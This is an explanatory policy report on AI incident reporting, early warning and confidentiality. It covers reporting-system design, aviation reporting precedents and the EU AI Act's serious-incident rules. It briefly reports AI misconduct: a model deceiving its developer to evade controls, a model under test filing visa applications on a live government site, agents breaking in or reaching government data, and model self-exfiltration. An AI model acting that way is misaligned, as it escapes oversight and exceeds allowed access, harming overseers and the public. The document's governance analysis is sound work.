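# Sharing AI risk information: incident reporting, early warning and confidentiality in national governance

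## What risk reports and early warnings are, and how they move between organisations

Risk reporting in artificial intelligence (AI) means telling someone who can act that an AI system has caused harm, has nearly caused harm, or has a flaw that could cause harm. Reports come from developers and their employees, researchers, businesses that use the systems, and members of the public. The receiving body is whoever gets a report first, usually a government agency or a specialist organisation. Onward sharing is when the receiving body passes all or part of the report to other agencies, companies or the public. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have run reporting systems for decades, but AI has few. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose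 AI, which includes large language models and other systems with many different uses. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

The vocabulary of AI risk reporting comes largely from safety engineering. A hazard is a condition, such as a flaw in a model, that could lead to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. An early-warning signal is a hazard, a near miss or a change in how often these events occur that suggests a larger harm may follow.

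Definitions of "incident" differ mainly on whether they include near misses. Wei and Heim include them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, does too, whereas the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm. Laws use narrower terms, and their definitions determine whether anyone has a duty to report. The EU's "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened. California's "critical safety incident" also covers one kind of event before any harm occurs, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

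### One flaw, followed from hazard to harm

Suppose a developer trains a language model that sometimes reads "µg" (micrograms) in a scanned note as "mg" (milligrams), a thousandfold error. Before the model is released, the flaw is a hazard. It has hurt nobody, so only people who test the model can find it: the developer's staff, red-teamers (testers who attack a model to expose its weaknesses), or a government evaluator with early access.

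A software company then builds the model into a tool that drafts prescriptions, and forty hospitals start using it. Wei and Heim call this stage a "situation", meaning a hazard in an environment where it can do damage. More people could now report the hazard, including the software company's engineers, hospital IT staff and any academic who tests the product. They may not know whether the fault lies in the model, the scanner or the tool.

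One night the tool drafts an order for 50 milligrams of a painkiller instead of 50 micrograms, and a pharmacist refuses to fill it. This is a near miss. The pharmacist, the doctor and perhaps the hospital's safety office know about it, but the developer won't unless one of them passes it on. A case like this in the United States can go to the confidential Problem Reporting Network run by ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, which extended the network to errors and near misses involving AI in August 2026 (ECRI, 2026). ECRI investigates each report and tells the submitter what it found. If it identifies a safety risk, it also sends a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

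At another hospital, nobody catches the mistake and a patient receives the dose. Those who could report the incident include the family, the treating doctors, the hospital, a coroner and a journalist. Even if they notice the harm, they may fail to trace it to an AI system. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety, risk or compliance, and 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, but most respondents have jobs that require them to know about such errors.

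One reason to collect reports before the last stage is that harmless incidents and near misses can far outnumber harmful ones. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. Nobody has established a comparable ratio for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses, although mature high-risk industries treat such monitoring as a normal part of detection. Automated monitoring does not make up for this. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

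Frequency can also be a signal. If ten hospitals each see one odd dose, each may dismiss it, but a body that receives all ten reports can see a pattern. EU financial regulation already applies this principle to computer failures. Under its rules, firms count related incidents with the same root cause together when they assess whether they have crossed a threshold (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026).

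### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026), a brief dated 12 May, distinguishes the three terms in its title in four ways. People often use these terms interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
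|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by an authority | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the context |
| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | Companies as senders, regulators and oversight bodies as receivers | Internal teams and affected parties, with outside help in serious cases |

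In the prescription case, the developer shares information when it warns competitors that models can misread "µg". The software company reports an incident when it notifies a regulator of the overdose before the reporting deadline, which is the time a law allows for notifying the regulator after an incident is discovered. Switching the tool off in forty hospitals is incident response. Sharing is usually voluntary and reporting is usually compulsory, though companies can also report by choice. In slides for a workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, the Frontier Model Forum described its work as information sharing and said it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

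The Forum uses this distinction to argue that most near misses and weak signals belong in voluntary channels, because a broad legal duty would bury serious reports under trivial ones and make companies wary of sharing. It also wants assurance that sharing a finding will not trigger a duty to report it. Its members are the companies that such duties would bind, which is a reason for caution about where it draws the line. Sidhu and colleagues cite the opposite proposal, by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to make reporting mandatory for all incidents and near misses. One argument for mandatory reporting is that harms that look minor individually can be severe in aggregate.

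The Forum warns that if deadlines are too short for companies to find the cause of an incident, they will file unreliable reports. The phased duty described by Wei and Heim addresses this objection. A company sends a brief notice soon after discovery and adds the analysis later, so the authority gets an early alert without having to wait for a finished investigation. The Forum also warns that a duty to report does not create the staff and procedures to act on the reports, which is true whatever the deadline.

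### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and reduced the design of a reporting system to seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning (improving systems to prevent a repeat) or accountability (penalties or corrective action for past harm) |
| Who submits and who receives | Citizen, outside expert or company to a government agency; industry employee to an agency or professional body; user to company; one government to another; anyone to an independent database |
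| Type of incident | Safety (harm to people, property or the environment), rights (violation of legal, civil or human rights) or security (an outsider exploits a weakness in the system) |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory with possible penalties for silence |
| Anonymity | Open (every recipient knows the reporter's identity), confidential (only some trusted people know it) or anonymous (only the reporter knows it) |
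| Action after the report | Sharing with trusted parties, disclosure to the public or those affected, audit or investigation, regulatory action such as a fine |

A reporting system's policy goal constrains most of the other choices about its design. A nurse or engineer has little reason to voluntarily report a mistake to an agency that may fine their employer for it. Systems meant for learning therefore tend to be non-punitive, and are often run by a body that has no power to punish. Systems meant for accountability tend to be compulsory and run by a regulator. Wei and Heim found few systems that achieve both goals, and suggest that governments wanting both use separate systems. US aviation, for example, has a confidential system for reporting near misses and a mandatory one for reporting accidents.

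Mandatory reporting can work if the rules on what must be reported leave few loopholes. Wei and Heim cite a study of US state laws that require companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the state attorney general. It found that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some of the laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

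How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. A general-purpose model can do harm in medicine, finance and policing at once, and Wei and Heim did not weigh the drawbacks of reporting against its benefits. The framework is most useful as a checklist of what proposals leave out. Wei and Heim examined 30 articles on AI incident reporting, and only three addressed all of its seven dimensions. Twenty-one did not discuss the reporter's anonymity, 18 did not settle whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 left out what would happen after a report.

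### Upward, sideways and downward

Reports travel upward when a company notifies a state agency and the state notifies the national government. Pesticide reporting in the United States runs through linked local, state and national systems, and each level can filter what it passes on, so that national officials see mainly cases of general importance. Filtering reduces the number of reports the upper levels must handle, but a local office may discard one that would have helped reveal a pattern. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally requires a country to have a national system before it joins the international one. A company can also report directly to the national government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State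 Department website.

Sideways routes carry reports between bodies at the same level. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a single point of contact that forwards each report to the agency concerned, sending reports of environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and reports of train accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration. In US cybersecurity, by contrast, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates, according to Wei and Heim. Companies usually share threat information through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body for their sector. AI developers now learn many lessons about threats and incidents in isolation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance among its proposals and considers an ISAC for AI as one way to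 do it.

Downward routes carry warnings to local bodies and possible victims. In the prescription case, the warning goes to the other hospitals that use the tool and to patients who may already have had a wrong dose. It may not reach them even when every upward report arrives on time, because a regulator may hold back the information for an investigation or may not know who uses the model.

Secrecy can both help and hinder all three routes. Fear of exposure is a main reason individuals do not report, and companies worry about lawsuits and competitors. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them. Governments respond by keeping reports confidential, by de-identifying them (removing details that would reveal who reported or whom a report concerns), or by offering a safe harbour, a legal promise that a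 report will not bring specified penalties or liability on the reporter. But the details that identify people are often the ones that others need. If the receiving body removes the names of the hospital, the tool and the model, other hospitals cannot tell whether they face the same risk, and an investigator with an anonymous report cannot contact the person who filed it. Publishing everything is also risky when the flaw is a security weakness, because attackers can read the warning.

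### How many countries have a working system

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, compares 24 countries on their readiness to govern advanced AI. The writing group came mainly from Chinese research institutions. The sample has 13 high-income countries, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany and Italy; eight upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil; and Egypt, Ethiopia and India. One of its 22 indicators concerns incident reporting, and it rests on six yes-or-no questions:

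- Does an official channel for AI incident reports exist?
- Do laws or formal rules oblige anyone to report?
- Does reporting explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks?
- Do formal arrangements exist for passing incident information between institutions or notifying the public?
- Have officials published records, since 2024, of receiving, handling or reporting specific AI incidents?
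- Have officials responded to incidents in the country that appear in public databases?

The answers place each country in one of five tiers.

| Tier | Conditions |
|---|---|
| S | Channel, legal duty, onward sharing and published handling, plus either near-miss coverage or official responses to database incidents |
| A | Channel, legal duty and published handling |
| B | Any one of channel, legal duty or onward sharing; or both published handling and official responses |
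| C | Either published handling or official responses |
| D | Conditions for C not met |

Six of the 24 countries reached tier S or A, both of which require a channel, a legal duty and published handling. The other 18 lacked at least one of the three. Official monitoring of AI risks is much more common than a working system for receiving reports, with 16 countries in the top two tiers for monitoring. Seven reached the top two tiers for exchanging risk information and holding exercises across borders.

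The total of six does not show how many countries cover near misses, because tier A does not require it and a country can reach tier S without it. General cybersecurity laws do not count towards a country's score, but EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, and state or provincial laws can count for a whole country. Scores are based only on public information, so a government that handles reports well but confidentially scores lower than one that publishes them.

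A legal duty to report may also reveal few incidents in practice. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent break-ins by AI agents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

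The survey describes the law and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and at least two governments have acted since. According to Hoefer, a White House task force said in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process. After an OpenAI agent gained access to government data, Australia accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory notification within fixed periods, UA.News reported in *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, citing The Guardian.

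## Aviation: confidential reports of near misses beside mandatory reports

Many proposals for AI incident reporting draw on aviation, which pairs confidential reports with mandatory ones. Wei and Heim call the confidential US system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the "gold standard" for voluntary systems run by a non-regulator.

ASRS was created after a warning circulated within one airline but did not reach others. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports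 Into Safer Skies* (2026). The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme in 1975, and NASA has operated ASRS since April 1976.

### A report's path through the US system

Suppose a pilot climbs past an assigned altitude because a chart is confusing. Nobody is hurt, but the pilot has broken a rule, and the next pilot to use the chart may do the same. The pilot can report the event on a paper or online form. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers, drone operators and anyone else who notices a safety problem can file reports too.

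The form goes to NASA because the FAA can fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's certificate. The FAA expected to learn more if a third party received and processed the reports, according to its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular describing the rules. NASA staffs the system with retired controllers, mechanics, and active and retired pilots, and bars its analysts from ongoing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

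The FAA does not ask NASA for the reports and may not use them in enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. It may still learn of the altitude violation in another way, for example from a controller. It can then make a finding of violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot lacks the necessary qualifications or competence.
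- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Filing is voluntary, and the 10-day limit is only a condition of this waiver. Controllers have a separate programme with its own terms. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases, the report includes the reporter's name. Filing with NASA does not replace any report that other rules require.

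NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to all other reports:

1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they may send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it.
2. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to analyse in full. NASA keeps only a broad classification of the others.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
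4. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and address. The time stamp on the strip proves when the pilot filed.
5. After a final check, the record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original.

NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name only after analysis, so it can question the reporter during the analysis and has no name to leak or hand over afterwards. The FAA stated in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

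NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients do. In 2023 an alert about confusing taxiway markings went to Los Angeles airport, which replied that it would repaint, enlarge and move a painted "X" that warns pilots off a closed area. Other hazards persist. In NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), the August issue of the system's newsletter, a controller describes small aircraft crossing the path of jets on one approach to Teterboro, New Jersey, and writes that controllers "have been screaming about this for years."

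In June 2026 NASA received 11,992 reports, up from about 400 a month when the system began. Airline and air-taxi pilots filed 5,792 of them, flight attendants 2,022 and controllers 432. NASA issued 35 alerts that month. Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts.

### Europe: one law for mandatory and voluntary reports

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires reports of many near misses. It defines an "occurrence" as a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could if left uncorrected. Pilots, controllers, ground handlers, airport safety staff and people who design, build or maintain aircraft must report occurrences that may pose a significant risk and fall into listed categories, such as near collisions and structural defects.

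Every company and every member state must also run a system for voluntary reports. It takes reports from people outside those professions, and reports of events or hazards that the mandatory system may miss. Companies pass on the voluntary reports that may involve a safety risk.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Report to the employer | The pilot, controller or other professional | 72 hours after becoming aware of the occurrence |
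| Report to the national authority, or to the EU's aviation safety agency for companies that it certifies | The company | 72 hours after becoming aware of the occurrence |
| Preliminary analysis | The company | 30 days |
| Final analysis | The company | Three months from the initial report, with extensions possible |
| Transfer to the European Central Repository | The national authority | 30 days |

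A European pilot's report therefore reaches both the employer and the regulator, the two bodies best placed to punish the pilot. The regulation protects pilots through rules, whereas the US system uses a separate institution. Under the regulation's central principle, "just culture", front-line staff are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they can still be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. This would protect the pilot with the confusing chart, but not a pilot who knowingly skipped a required check to save time.

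Authorities should not start proceedings over an unpremeditated violation that they know about only from a report, but national criminal law can override this protection, and victims can still sue. Someone who had a duty to report an occurrence but deliberately did not loses the protection if a colleague's report names them.

Each company must appoint people to handle reports independently, and the databases contain no names. Under the regulation, a "disidentified" report omits personal data such as names and addresses, and an "anonymised" report also omits the company's name and any other detail that could reveal who was involved. Aviation authorities and accident investigators can use the repository, while outsiders must apply for information and receive it in anonymised form.

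The European Commission's *On the implementation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2020), a review of the first five years, found these protections incomplete. Eleven member states had failed to designate the body responsible for upholding just culture, and the Commission opened infringement cases. In small companies, colleagues could still infer from the circumstances who was involved. Outsiders had made only 86 requests for information from the repository by the end of 2019, and the authorities refused six of them. By contrast, NASA's public database has had more than 420,000 searches since 2006.

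### Does reporting make flying safer?

The Commission found that Europe's accident rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per million flights after the regulation took effect. Using a model, it estimated that the rate would have stayed constant without the regulation. But airlines, manufacturers and regulators were improving safety in other ways at the same time, and the Commission could not isolate the effect of reporting. It concluded only that the regulation had "likely made a certain contribution".

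The US evidence consists mainly of changes that followed from reports. NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and played a part in the origins of collision-avoidance systems. NASA runs ASRS and so has an interest in this account, though it also acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

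More reports do not necessarily mean more learning. Annual additions to the European repository rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, but some governments told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. Report counts also do not show the true rate of danger, because they can change with traffic and people's willingness to report as well as with risk. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA does not verify what reporters tell it.

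Reporting is nearly complete for some kinds of event. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Most of these reports come from one central system, and at least ten others supply the rest. Unlike a bird strike, which often leaves a mark on the aircraft, a near miss may leave only a pilot's memory and a radar track.

### The warnings before the Washington collision

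On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026), who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), presented the investigators' comparison of voluntary reports with automatically recorded data.

| Source | What it counted near the airport | Average |
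|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to one voluntary programme | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | About 18 a year |
| Radar-based flight data | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of airplanes, 2018 to 2025 | 5.6 a month |
| Ground receivers | Collision-avoidance instructions in cockpits, April 2023 to March 2025 | About 15 a month |
| FAA's automated risk system | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 a month |

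Other voluntary systems held more reports, so the total number of reported close calls was higher than 18 a year. The machine counts also depend on how "close" is defined. Michigan Public (2025) reported that, of 15,214 close encounters between October 2021 and December 2024, 85 brought the aircraft within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Pilots' reports could show that the hazard existed, but not how often it occurred.

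The FAA had enough information to see the danger but missed it. Its automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers looked mainly for rule violations and did not normally search the voluntary reports. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving or removing the helicopter route after a near miss in 2013. They later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the pilots' chart, but the agency refused because its specifications reserved that term for hazards on the ground.

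Helicopter operators were also largely unaware that their aircraft were triggering collision warnings in airliners, because the FAA had no established process for telling them. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the contributing factors. The board recommended creating a public database of close encounters and promptly notifying everyone involved in each one.

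An NTSB official told the board that air traffic staff feared retaliation for reporting and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash*. Wei and Heim raise a related concern that a regulator responsible for receiving reports may avoid seeking ones that could damage its own reputation. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, so some reports concern its own work.

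The problem extends beyond one airport. In March 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA lacked an integrated approach to analysing data on runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway (AVweb, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*).

### How far the analogy with AI holds

ASRS receives reports from thousands of people a month who fly similar aircraft under common procedures. If a chart confuses one crew, it will probably confuse another, and analysts can file both reports under the same heading. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, which makes reports harder to de-identify. Their products also change often, so a warning about one version may not apply to the next.

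The causes of AI incidents are also harder to establish. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when an attacker compromises an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal. An agent may combine tools, data sources and other agents while it runs, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. The people involved may give differing accounts of what happened, and there is no standard for reporting such incidents. Aviation has an advantage here, but it is easy to exaggerate, since the NTSB found that even aviation lacked a standard measure of when two aircraft are too close.

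The people who see AI's harms are more scattered than those who see aviation's, even though AI may have fewer developers than aviation has airlines. Wei and Heim compare them with the people who encounter harm from pesticides. US pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and hospitals. A confidential channel for developers' staff would miss much of what hospitals, businesses and members of the public see. State, federal and industry engineers jointly wrote the guidelines for the US dam industry's incident notification database, but companies and governments have not yet given AI incident databases comparable support.

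Several features of the aviation systems do not depend on standard equipment or a large workforce. One is that reports go to a body that cannot punish the reporter. Such a body could also take reports about the regulator's own failures. The Teterboro and Washington cases suggest that the agency that receives a warning should also have to reply and explain what it will do.

Just culture also applies to AI. The FAA's waiver is valuable to pilots because they can lose their certificates. AI engineers generally have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit, so the European rules against reprisals by employers are the closer model. Those rules protect individuals, but the regulation also calls for penalties on organisations that detect a safety deficiency and fail to address it.

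The European timetable of early notice and later analysis also suits AI. The practice of questioning reporters before removing their names does too, although an AI analyst may need the technical record as much as the person's account. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend collecting message histories, execution logs and details of connected systems. They warn that the EU's six-month minimum retention period for some AI logs may end before anyone recognises a slow attack. NTSB investigators found a similar problem in aviation, where the aircraft that had triggered a collision warning could be hard to identify months later.

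## The European Union: serious-incident reports to the AI Office and national authorities

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly requires companies to report incidents only after harm has occurred, whereas EU aviation law requires pilots and mechanics to report many events that hurt nobody. One reporting duty in the Act applies to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and the other to providers of AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, policing and medicine. As of December 2026, only the duty on model providers has much practical effect.

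### Two duties with different recipients

Article 55(1)(c) covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this class. Providers must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose models.

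Article 73 covers AI systems that are high-risk either because of their use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because they are part of a product that the EU already regulates for safety, such as a medical device. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on the market, in the member state where the incident occurred.

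A provider is a company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A hospital or bank that uses the system is a deployer. One event can trigger reporting duties under both Article 73 and Article 55, because a high-risk system may run on another company's general-purpose model. Draft guidance on Article 73 from the European Commission (2025) does not cover Article 55 reports, so each duty has its own instructions.

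Article 55 does not define "undue delay" or list what a report must contain. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) does both. Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can choose to sign the Code and then rely on it to show that they comply. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

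The Code has limited legal force. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, state that codes of practice create no presumption of conformity. In principle, the AI Office could still decide that a company had reported too late even if it met the Code's deadlines.

### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties use the definition in Article 3(49), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. It covers malfunctions of an AI system and other incidents involving one, provided that they lead, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four outcomes:

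- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition includes harm that an AI system causes "indirectly", so a patient's injury can count even if a doctor approved the wrong dose the software suggested. The system does not have to malfunction, since the definition also covers an "incident" in which it worked as designed.

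Point (b) is narrow because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, which may exclude a power grid failure that engineers repair within hours. Point (c) is broader than the others because it has no threshold of severity. A recruitment tool that unlawfully rejects women falls under point (c) even if it causes no physical or financial damage.

The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service, except testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Code, however, commits its signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle".

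Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers accidents during internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports the view that the exemption puts testing outside the Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report a break-in by its models in July 2026, but that it may not cover future cases.

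### Deadlines

| | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states) | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or self-exfiltration of a model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
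| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
| Initial report | May be incomplete | Must cover seven listed items, as far as the provider knows them |
| Interim reports | None specified | At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved |
| Final report | A complete report, with no fixed date | Within 60 days after the incident is resolved |

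The time limits in Article 73 are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The time limits run from when the provider, or where applicable the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

The Code's reporting period starts later, when the model provider becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code also allows for "exceptional circumstances". Several contracts may separate a developer from the person who was hurt, and the developer may hear about the injury weeks afterwards, if at all. To shorten this delay, the Code requires signatories to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that build on their models, about any direct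 channels for reporting to the developer or the authorities.

The five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches may conflict with the Act's definition of a serious incident, because copying a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) does not necessarily harm anyone's health, property or rights. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority if the two conflict, so a developer could argue that a theft is not yet a serious incident. The AI Office could answer that losing a very valuable model is serious harm to property.

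After reporting under Article 73, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. This preserves evidence, but the requirement applies even when the change is an urgent repair of a dangerous fault.

### What goes into a report

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, providers can use the template to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), and its fields follow the Code's list of required information. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports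 that the Commission wanted the template to make reporting consistent and transparent.

The Code's list has nine items. The initial report covers seven of them:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm, and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. which model was involved;
5. what material shows the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do;
7. what the company recommends that the authorities do.

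The other two items can wait for later reports. One is a root-cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any pattern in the company's monitoring data that may be connected to the incident.

A company that lacks a piece of information records that it is missing and supplies it later. If similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company can add them to its report on the first one, which reduces paperwork and shows the AI Office that the incidents may be related.

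Signatories must keep the information they gather for at least five years, compared with the Act's six-month minimum for some logs. The longer period does not help if a company deleted the relevant logs before it noticed anything wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that such evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten, and that the Commission therefore considers it essential that providers keep records before an incident occurs.

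Guidance on Article 73 has moved more slowly. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a consultation notice dated 26 September, presented draft guidance and a separate reporting template for high-risk systems. The Commission also asked for examples of how the duty interacts with other reporting rules. Some providers of high-risk systems already have equivalent duties under other EU laws, so Article 73 requires them to report only infringements of fundamental-rights obligations.

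### Near misses and admissions

A near miss does not by itself trigger a report under Article 73 or the Code. The AI Office can still learn of one, for example if a serious incident follows, because the developer's report must include any data on near misses that the developer can reasonably connect to the incident.

A developer must also update its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, if incidents or near misses involving the model "or a similar model" have materially undermined that explanation. It has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and then five business days to give the AI Office access to it. For its most capable models, it must in most cases provide an updated report at least every six months.

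This makes the Code stricter than the Act, but it leaves the developer to judge which near misses matter. The AI Office receives reports of near misses only after a developer has found a pattern in them or someone has been harmed, whereas NASA can search pilots' reports for patterns itself.

The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, which compares this with EU data-protection law, where notifying a breach does not automatically lead to sanctions. This protection is weaker than a safe harbour, because the AI Office can still investigate and fine a developer that files a report. The AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the law, whereas NASA has no power over the pilots who report to it.

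The Code also gives employees some protection. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include staff knowing how to raise concerns and companies not retaliating against workers who tell authorities about systemic risks, if the workers have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations.

### Which authority tells which

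| Sender | Recipient | What they must pass on | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| National authority | European Commission | Any serious incident, whether or not the authority has acted on it | Immediately |
| Market surveillance authority | National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies | Notice of an incident under point (c) | No deadline |
| AI Office, for high-risk systems that it supervises | Market surveillance authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based | The relevant information | "Promptly" |

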